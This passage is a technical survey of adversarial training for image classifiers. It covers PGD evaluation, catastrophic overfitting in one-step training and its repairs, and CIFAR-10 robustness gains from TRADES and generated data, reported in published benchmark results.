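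PGD also overstated the ℓ2 robustness of the MNIST network, whose apparent resistance was partly due to gradient masking. The attack that exposed this used no gradients, so the result does not contradict the conjecture, but it shows that resistance to PGD can be weak evidence of robustness under conditions that differ from those in training.

Rotations and translations are further still from the ℓ∞ ball. If a white stroke on a black background moves by one pixel, pixels at its edge change by up to 1 on a 0 to 1 scale, more than three times the MNIST limit, although the digit looks the same. A rotation and a translation involve only three numbers, so an attacker can search them without gradients. He can try every combination of 30 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 750 images in all, and keep any that the network misclassifies. The warm-up of the *Unrestricted Adversarial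 Examples Challenge* tests defences with this kind of grid search, alongside ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) changed the starting image instead. The attack first rescales and shifts the brightness of test images, which moves them away from the training data while the network still classifies them correctly. The ordinary ε-ball around such an image is more likely to contain an adversarial example. The networks from both challenges had this weakness, and exploiting it does not require a larger perturbation or a different norm.

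A larger ε can also defeat a network quickly. In August 2026, Durgule reported results for two small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing images, and tested with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts:

| Training limit, on a 0 to 1 scale | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy (%) at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
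| ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Doubling ε beyond the training limit removed nearly all of the first network's robustness. Training with the larger limit reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

### Training against several norms

A trainer can add other perturbations to the allowed set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes the simple approach of running one attack per norm and training on the results, which is hard to tune and can leave the network much weaker under one norm than another. It proposes a single attack that decides between the norms at every step:

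1. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
2. Take one step suited to each norm, and project each result back into its own ball.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

The CIFAR-10 network reached 47.0% accuracy against all three together, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) on a 0 to 1 scale.

Comparing three candidates instead of one adds two forward passes to every attack step. The larger drawback is that the network has to resist more kinds of perturbation at once. Adding perturbations to the allowed set cannot lower the worst-case loss of any given network, and a solution that helps with one norm can hurt with another, as the thresholding filters on MNIST seem to do.

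Three norms still leave out most changes that preserve what an image shows. The benchmark MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including elastic distortion, colour changes and changes to the compressed JPEG data. It ranks networks separately by their average and worst results.

### How reliable PGD is as a test

The original case for the conjecture relied partly on loss curves that levelled off at similar heights. Croce and Hein found that such levelling off is weak evidence that an attack has reached the maximum. On the networks from Madry's group and one other, PGD with momentum levelled off at a lower loss than APGD reached, for every fixed step size they tried.

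The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with the scale-free loss. Better step-size control lowered the average by only one or two points. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable on every network. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin-based loss during one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average.

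Durgule also concluded that loss curves do not measure robustness, because his two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the last step (0.388 and 0.440), although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale differ by 60 points. But he recorded the published curves at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. To support his conclusion, he would need to compare the curves at ε = 0.2.

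His measurements of gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 in the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained with ε = 0.2. The network with less stable gradients was more robust, so a smooth attack path is not a reliable sign of robustness, nor is an erratic one proof of gradient masking. The study covers one small architecture and does not include AutoAttack, which might have lowered some accuracies.

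AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed a CIFAR-10 network with 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack and 68.94% under APGD combined with BPDA. The need for BPDA suggests that some operation in the network was masking useful gradients. This gap is about as large as the one between PGD and AutoAttack on the 2017 network. Gaps can be far larger, and Zhang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one noisy defence from 61.8% to 11.3%.

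A network that resists PGD may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks, including ones that use gradients. PGD's claim to universality has held up only for networks trained against PGD and tested on ordinary images within the same ℓ∞ ball. On the two challenge networks, PGD with restarts came within two points of the best known attack, and careful tuning closed most of that gap on MNIST.

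## Why one-step training collapses and how it has been repaired

Training against a one-step attack takes about a quarter of the computation of training against 7-step PGD, but the networks trained this way in 2016 and 2017 had almost no accuracy under the strongest iterative attacks. Researchers have since worked out much of why this happens, and some one-step methods now come close to PGD training.

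### Two ways to get a low loss

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues diagnosed the ImageNet network. One-step training looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\big]$$

The attacked image x_FGSM also depends on θ, because the attacker computes it from the network's own gradient. A flexible enough network can therefore make this loss small in two ways. One is to be robust, so that no image in the ball has a high loss. The other is a loss that curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there is a bad guide. The one-step attack then produces a harmless image, although the ball contains harmful ones:

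$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a learning system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

To find out which solution the 2016 network had reached, they ran the one-step least-likely-class attack and an iterative attack on 1,000 test images:

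| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the one-step and iterative perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| One-step loss as a share of the iterative loss | 19% | 7% |
| Average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. After adversarial training, the one-step perturbation was almost unrelated to the better one. Because the gradient was longer, the loss cannot simply be flat around the images.

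The transfer results are easier to interpret than the similarity, because the similarity was already low for the ordinary network. With ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, the adversarially trained network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of images attacked with its own gradient, and 36.3% of images attacked with the gradient of an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker with full knowledge of the network therefore caused about a third as many extra errors as one who had never seen it.

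Training had made the attack itself worse. Adversarial images made on an ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error of 39.2%, while images made on the adversarially trained version gave it only 31.1%. A network that had only learned to resist its own training attack might show the same pattern, but its adversarial images should still fool other networks as often as an ordinary network's do.

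### A random step before the gradient

If the loss is misleading only close to the original image, an attacker can move away before he measures the slope. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a random step of size α, followed by a gradient step with what remains of the limit:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

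Here z is random noise from a normal distribution. With ε = 16 and α = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, each colour value moves up or down by 8 at random and then by another 8 in the direction of the gradient. About half the values end up where they started, so this looks like a weaker attack than a full step of 16. On ImageNet, with the least-likely class as the target, it was stronger:

| Error (%) at ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained |
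|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

On the ordinary network, the gradient at the clean image is a better first step than a random direction for finding adversarial examples, but on the adversarially trained network it is worse.

Training against the random-step attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and its accuracy was over 90% under the same attack but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

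### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution is possible because the strength of the attack depends on the parameters of the network being trained. Ensemble adversarial training uses other networks, whose parameters stay fixed, to make some of the adversarial images, so the network in training cannot weaken those images. For each minibatch, the program chooses at random between the network in training and one of the fixed networks. It uses the chosen network to make one-step adversarial versions of half the images, then trains on the mixture, as in 2016.

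Tramèr and colleagues tested the results with 20 transfer attacks from networks that had played no part in training, and reported the worst:

| Error (%), ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale | Clean | Own one-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
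| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Adding a third fixed network barely helped against transferred attacks. It also made the attack computed on the trained network itself much more effective, because fewer of the training images came from that attack. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using fixed networks at all rather than from using many.

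Gradient masking also decreased. With three fixed networks, the one-step attack again reached 18% of the iterative loss, and two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step. The network's gradients had become informative again, but it was still easy to fool, and about as vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks as the 2016 network had been.

The method did well when attackers had no access to the network. In a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, the Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy on an easy set of images. The organizers scored defences by their average over all submitted attacks, so a defence could score well despite failing badly against some of them. The winner of the final round fell to 11.8% accuracy under some attacks, while a defence that randomly altered images before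 passing them to the ensemble-trained network stayed above 53% under all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error under a future transfer attack, provided that attack is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Within a year, Kannan and colleagues found a stronger transfer attack by computing the images on a network trained against a multi-step attack.

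### Free and fast adversarial training

Two later methods made robust training cheap enough to revive interest in single gradients. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training. One backward pass can supply both the parameter gradient and the input gradient, but PGD training computes them in separate passes. Free training uses both from the same pass:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images in a minibatch.
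2. Compute both gradients in one backward pass.
3. Move the parameters downhill.
4. Move δ uphill by a signed step and clip it to the ball.
5. Repeat on the same minibatch several times, then carry δ over to the next one.

Training repeats each minibatch m times but makes only 1/m as many passes through the training set, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training. The perturbation builds up over the repeats until it resembles one from an iterative attack, although each gradient used to build it was computed with the weights from one update earlier.

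In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM but started it from a random point in the ball. Their method computes one gradient there, takes one signed step and clips the result to the ball, which makes it PGD with a single step.

The gradient step is about as large as ε, whereas the random-step attack of 2017 divided ε between noise and gradient. For example, suppose ε and the step are both 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, and the gradient pushes a colour value upwards. If the random start is positive, the value ends 8 above its original value after clipping. If the start is negative, it ends between 0 and 8 above. Half the values therefore reach the edge of the ball, and the average change is 6, whereas plain FGSM would change every value by 8.

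Comparing such methods is difficult when every group uses its own network and schedule. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty of them with the same settings. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale and the standard deviation over three runs:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
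|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 33 |
| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 32 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 117 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training, here over roughly the last 2,000 updates, and uses it as the final network. Pan and Yao applied it to the one-step methods too, so the fair comparison is with the last row. The method in that row is at least six points ahead of every other and takes about 3.7 times as long as training with a random start.

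Plain FGSM training reaches 37.28% only because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images. The large spread in the random-start results suggests that training with a random start also failed in some runs.

### What a collapse looks like

One-step training often goes well for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then fails suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. Accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network remained robust to FGSM. The collapse was not visible in the training loss or clean accuracy. In three runs, it occurred between epochs 19 and 21.

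Pan then repeated the training and saved the network far more often. The steepest part of the fall took only 75 updates, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 updates apart, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM had stopped finding useful perturbations. Clean accuracy may have improved because the network was training on images that were no longer really adversarial.

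A weak iterative attack does not reveal the collapse. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under three PGD steps of size 2 on a 0 to 255 scale.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM steps of different sizes to attack a collapsed network that had been trained with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. Its accuracy was high at a step of 6 but dropped sharply at a step of 2, so the smaller step was the more effective attack. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet in 2016, when training with a fixed ε made the network robust only to that ε.

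Some similarity measures drop shortly before the collapse. In Pan's runs, the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 updates before accuracy under PGD fell. Teymourian and colleagues measure the similarity between the input gradient that the attack uses and the one at the attacked image. This takes less compute because the second gradient can be obtained during the parameter update with almost no extra work. In their CIFAR-10 run, this similarity began to drop about 50 updates before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

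The collapse reaches some images earlier than others. Pan found that 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 updates before the median one, and that these tended to be images the network had classified by a narrow margin. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report supporting evidence in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. They split each minibatch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled ε from 8 to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when the larger perturbations went to the images the network was most confident about, but was prone to collapse when they went to the images it was least confident about.

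### Repairs

If a network collapses because its gradient changes too quickly around each image, training can penalize such changes directly. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η nearby and adds a penalty of the form

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

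The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear. Reducing it requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation.

N-FGSM (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) uses stronger noise and no clipping. If the noise can be as large as 16 in either direction on a 0 to 255 scale and the step is 8, a colour value that the gradient pushes upwards can change by anywhere from −8 to +24. The network therefore trains on a much wider range of perturbations, including images outside the ball within which it must later be robust. This requires no extra computation.

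*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a third method, AAER, which is based on abnormal adversarial examples. These are training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-dimensional case where FGSM overshot the peak. A few appear before the collapse. AAER penalises how much the network's behaviour varies on these images, which discourages the distortion while it is still slight.

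In the benchmark, all three avoided the large failures of the random start on CIFAR-10. These are the results with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, along with those for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 94 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 32 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 136 |
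| AAER, with N-FGSM noise | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 31 | 8.74 ± 11.65 | not listed |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 117 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 476 |

GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and was less robust, which defeats its purpose. The spread in AAER's results on the same dataset suggests that it collapsed in at least one run.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. The slope along the attack direction is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic along this line and its slope is falling, the peak is at

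$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

In the earlier example with the loss 1 + δ − 1.2δ², the slope is 1 at zero and 0.4 after a step of 0.25. The formula gives 0.25/0.6 = 0.417, which is exactly where the loss peaks, the point that FGSM overshot.

Computing g′ before the attack would need an extra gradient, so SORA uses a running average of the slope ratio from earlier minibatches. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant of about 5 on a 0 to 255 scale and caps the result at 2ε. With ε = 8, a ratio of 0.5 gives a maximum step of about 10, and any ratio above 0.68 gives the cap of 16. Each colour value then gets its own random step between zero and this maximum.

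On CIFAR-10, SORA used the cap almost throughout, so its adaptation had little effect. The adaptation mattered more on PathMNIST, a collection of images of human tissue. With ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 1.89% for AAER. Teymourian and colleagues gave each competing method the best settings from its own paper. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. Tuning a fast method for every new dataset may take more computation than the method saves.

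A larger ε is also a hard test. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. FGSM with a random start and GradAlign both collapsed in all three runs.

### Four explanations

The degenerate minimum is where a collapsed network ends up, but it doesn't explain how training gets there. The parameter gradient doesn't account for how an update will change the next attack, so something else has to lead training towards a network against which its own attack is ineffective.

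Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to curvature. FGSM with a fixed step produces examples only in a narrow region around each image, so training lowers the loss there without constraining it between the image and those examples. The decision boundary begins to wrap around the original image and the attacked one, leaving a pocket of misclassified points between them that PGD finds by taking smaller steps.

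They argue that variety in the perturbations prevents this, but their experiment supports only part of the argument. On PathMNIST, SORA had 45.56% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Removing the random step for each colour value lowered accuracy only to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive maximum lowered it to 17.23%. Choosing the right step size evidently matters much more than varying it from one colour value to the next.

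Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the parameters that barely changes the training loss. A running average of the parameters, which lags behind the current ones, kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD during the collapse. Pan interpolated linearly between the averaged and collapsed parameters, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69 to 77% of its value. The training loss is therefore almost flat along a path from the robust solution to the collapsed one, so nothing pushes a network back once it has drifted.

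This is good evidence on why collapsed networks don't recover, but weaker evidence on why they collapse. Pan argues that on a level path, minibatch noise makes the parameters wander, and averaging cancels most of the wandering. But in plain FGSM training, the average eventually follows the parameters into collapse, and resetting to it gives only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. Random wandering doesn't explain such a steady push in one direction, even though plain FGSM is the case in which Pan measured the path.

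Zhao and colleagues, in the paper on backdoors, offer a possible explanation for that push. A backdoor is a hidden association between a trigger pattern and a class, which an attacker usually plants by altering the training data. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class and that the network learns to classify by this pattern, as in label leaking. To test this, they computed the average perturbation for each class and added a loss term that drives individual perturbations away from it. With ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, this prevented the collapse. The final network had 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% without the term.

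The same term also makes the perturbations more varied, so its success does not show that triggers are the cause. In another of their measurements, perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped almost completely after it. An obvious class pattern would produce the reverse, so this result is difficult for the theory to explain. Zhao and colleagues reply that the pattern is only a small part of the perturbation.

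According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network forgets features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A score for these features fell to 2.1 after the collapse, when robust accuracy was near zero. The score was measured at three points in training, the last of them after the collapse, so it cannot show whether the forgetting causes the collapse or results from it.

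Some experiments distinguish between the explanations. If the loss merely hid the harmful perturbations, accuracy under FGSM would be about the same as clean accuracy. After a collapse, accuracy under FGSM is often higher than clean accuracy, so the perturbation must be helping the network. The random-label test by He and colleagues in 2023 confirmed this, since a collapsed network mostly predicted whichever label the attacker had used. Triggers account for that result, unlike curvature alone. LIET, a method that removes label information during training, also fits the trigger explanation. It reached 49.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, at least two points above GradAlign, N-FGSM and AAER.

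The explanations also differ on where the network is damaged. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks have a few weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers kept training stable in all three runs at ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, but an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. Pan tried to undo a collapse by restoring the 20% of the network's weight arrays that had changed most. This raised accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was widespread.

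Both findings can be right. A few weights may be enough for the network to recover the label from the perturbation, as He and colleagues found when removing a single channel eliminated most of the accuracy under FGSM. Once the network can do this, the training loss no longer depends on robustness, so all the other weights can change without preserving it.

The timing favors the curvature explanation, because the gradient directions separate before robustness falls. The most plausible sequence is that the loss becomes curved first, the perturbation then becomes a usable clue to the label, and the level path then lets the rest of the network drift. But no group has tracked all of these changes in the same training run, so the order of the first two steps is a guess.

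### Does one-step training beat PGD training?

Several papers from 2026 claim that it can. The claim by Zhao and colleagues in the paper on error amplification depends on the attack used for testing. Their method, DDG, gives smaller perturbations to images the network is unsure of and adjusts the labels of those it misclassifies. They compare it with LAS-AWP, which trains with 10 attack steps. All tests used ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

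| Accuracy (%) | DDG, 10-step PGD | LAS-AWP, 10-step PGD | DDG, AutoAttack | LAS-AWP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.44 | 56.37 | 48.08 | 49.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.42 | 32.58 | 26.54 | 27.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 24.35 | 24.10 | 16.85 | 18.21 |

DDG wins on all three datasets under PGD but loses on all three under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by more than 12 points, nearly twice as much as for LAS-AWP. The label adjustment may be part of the reason. Without it, accuracy was 2.2 points lower under PGD but a point higher under an attack that targets the easiest wrong class. DDG is still slightly more accurate under AutoAttack than MART, another 10-step method.

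Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, many of them surpass PGD, but only without weight averaging.

Pan's own method comes closest. It trains on the clean image's label and penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 this collapsed in half the runs, so Pan added a safeguard that resets the parameters to their running average if accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs this accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. Raising the threshold to 10 delayed the reset in one run by an epoch, and that run ended at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%.

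| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%), ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale | LIET | Pan's method | PGD with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 50.49 ± 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 26.90 ± 0.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 20.47 ± 0.11 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

Pan's method ties with PGD on CIFAR-10 in about half the time, but its clean accuracy averages 79.7%, compared with PGD's 82.4%. It leads slightly on the other two datasets, where the safeguard never triggered in the reported runs. Pan tuned the penalty strengths separately for each dataset, while the PGD networks trained without penalties. The leads may therefore come from the penalties and the tuning, and PGD might lead again if it were trained with the same penalties. There is also little evidence that the safeguard works, because four CIFAR-10 runs without a collapse are compatible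 with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

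## What data, compute and model size have added on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best CIFAR-10 network on record has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the network that Madry's group released in 2017. More than half of the gain came after researchers began adding training images from outside CIFAR-10, many of them generated by other neural networks. Better training procedures and larger networks account for most of the rest.

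### The CIFAR-10 record since 2017

The leaderboard RobustBench makes the steps visible. The two numbers in a network's name are its depth in layers and the factor by which its layers are widened:

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
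| 2019 | Added unlabeled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | PGD training, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| 2020 | Larger network, no added images | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | Larger network, added photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
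| 2023 | The same number of images, modified layers | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two large networks from 2020 come closest to a controlled comparison because they share an architecture and a research group. The one trained with added photographs scored 8.7 points higher. The same group's WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with added photographs. The large network trained with them has about seven times as many parameters but scored only 3.1 points higher.

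One entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score than the record. It adds an operation to the 2024 network after training and scores 75.28%, but an attack that works around that operation lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the 2024 network first.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, a network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones, so people usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, showed that doing so is harmful in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in learning rate, then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They found this robust overfitting on four image datasets,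 including ImageNet, and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits on the perturbation.

In the PGD-trained network of Robey and colleagues, this decline was 6.4 points in accuracy under 40-step PGD but only half a point in clean accuracy, so someone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed it.

The remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets some images aside, attacks them with PGD after each pass through the training set, and keeps the parameters that did best. These images must be separate from the test set, or the reported robust accuracy will be too high. Rice and colleagues reported that early stopping matched the gains of virtually every newer method of the time, and that no standard regularizer did significantly better on its own. The leaderboard fits this claim, since plain PGD training with early stopping scores about the same as the TRADES loss, although the early-stopped network is twice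 as wide.

Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause, which is that the robustness a network learns on training images carries over poorly to new ones, as it did with the wide network of 2017.

### TRADES and the return of the clean term

Madry's group had dropped the clean image from the loss. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues brought it back in 2019 with TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They started from an identity. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the network misclassifies it unmodified, or because the network classifies it correctly but some allowed perturbation changes the answer. The first kind of failure calls for better classification and the second for more stable answers, so TRADES has a term for each:

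$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the image, and β sets the balance between the terms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities p is from another list q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

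The 2014 mixture also weighed a clean term against an adversarial one, but both of its terms compared the network's answer with the true label. The second term of TRADES compares the network's answer on the attacked image with its answer on the clean one, and never uses the label. Two images from a problem with two classes show the difference, with β = 5:

| Probability on the correct label, clean and attacked | Clean loss | Loss on the attacked image, as in the mixture | Second term of TRADES |
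|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.10 |

TRADES heavily penalizes the network on the first image, where the attack changed a correct answer. On the second image, which the network gets wrong anyway, nearly all the penalty comes from the clean loss. With the mixture, most of the adversarial loss comes from the second image instead. TRADES also has a weakness. Its attack may look for any change in the output, so if a perturbation happens to correct a wrong answer, the second term penalizes that change too.

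The attack is PGD, usually with ten steps. It must start at a random point because at δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the divergence is zero. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted computation in units of one forward pass. Ten attack steps and the clean output they need take 21 units, and computing the TRADES loss and its gradient takes another 6. An ordinary update takes 3 units, so a TRADES update takes nine times as much computation.

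### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a theoretical reason for the gap between training and test images in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, each example is a list of d numbers. The two classes have the averages μ and −μ, where the entries of μ are about 1 in size, and every number also carries random noise with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with under 1% clean error. To resist an ℓ∞ attacker with a constant ε, any learning method at all needs a number of examples n of at least about

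$$n \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

A simple classifier shows where the extra examples go. Multiply each of n training examples by its label, which is 1 or −1, average them to get weights w, and classify new examples by the sign of w·x. The noise left in w has random signs, so it mostly cancels when w meets a clean example. But an attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in logistic regression, and in that sum the noise does not cancel. Take d = 10,000, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, in the same units as μ:

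| Training examples | Average clean margin | Standard deviation of the margin | Reduction by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,650 | 16,450 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 640 | 6,550 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 430 | 5,010 |

A classifier trained on one example has a clean margin six standard deviations above zero, so it almost never misclassifies clean inputs, but an attacker can nearly always make the margin negative. Training on ten examples is enough to resist the attack.

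The need for more examples depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every input value is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust than to be accurate on unperturbed inputs, but rounding the input first removed this gap. This resembles MNIST, where robust networks rely heavily on thresholding filters and robust accuracy carried over well to new digits.

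### Unlabeled and generated images

Labels are expensive, but training for stability does not require them, as the second term of TRADES shows. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar photographs from a larger collection, and then trained a robust network on both sets. Although some of the new labels were wrong, the network reached 59.53%, well above every method in the table that used only the original 50,000 training images.

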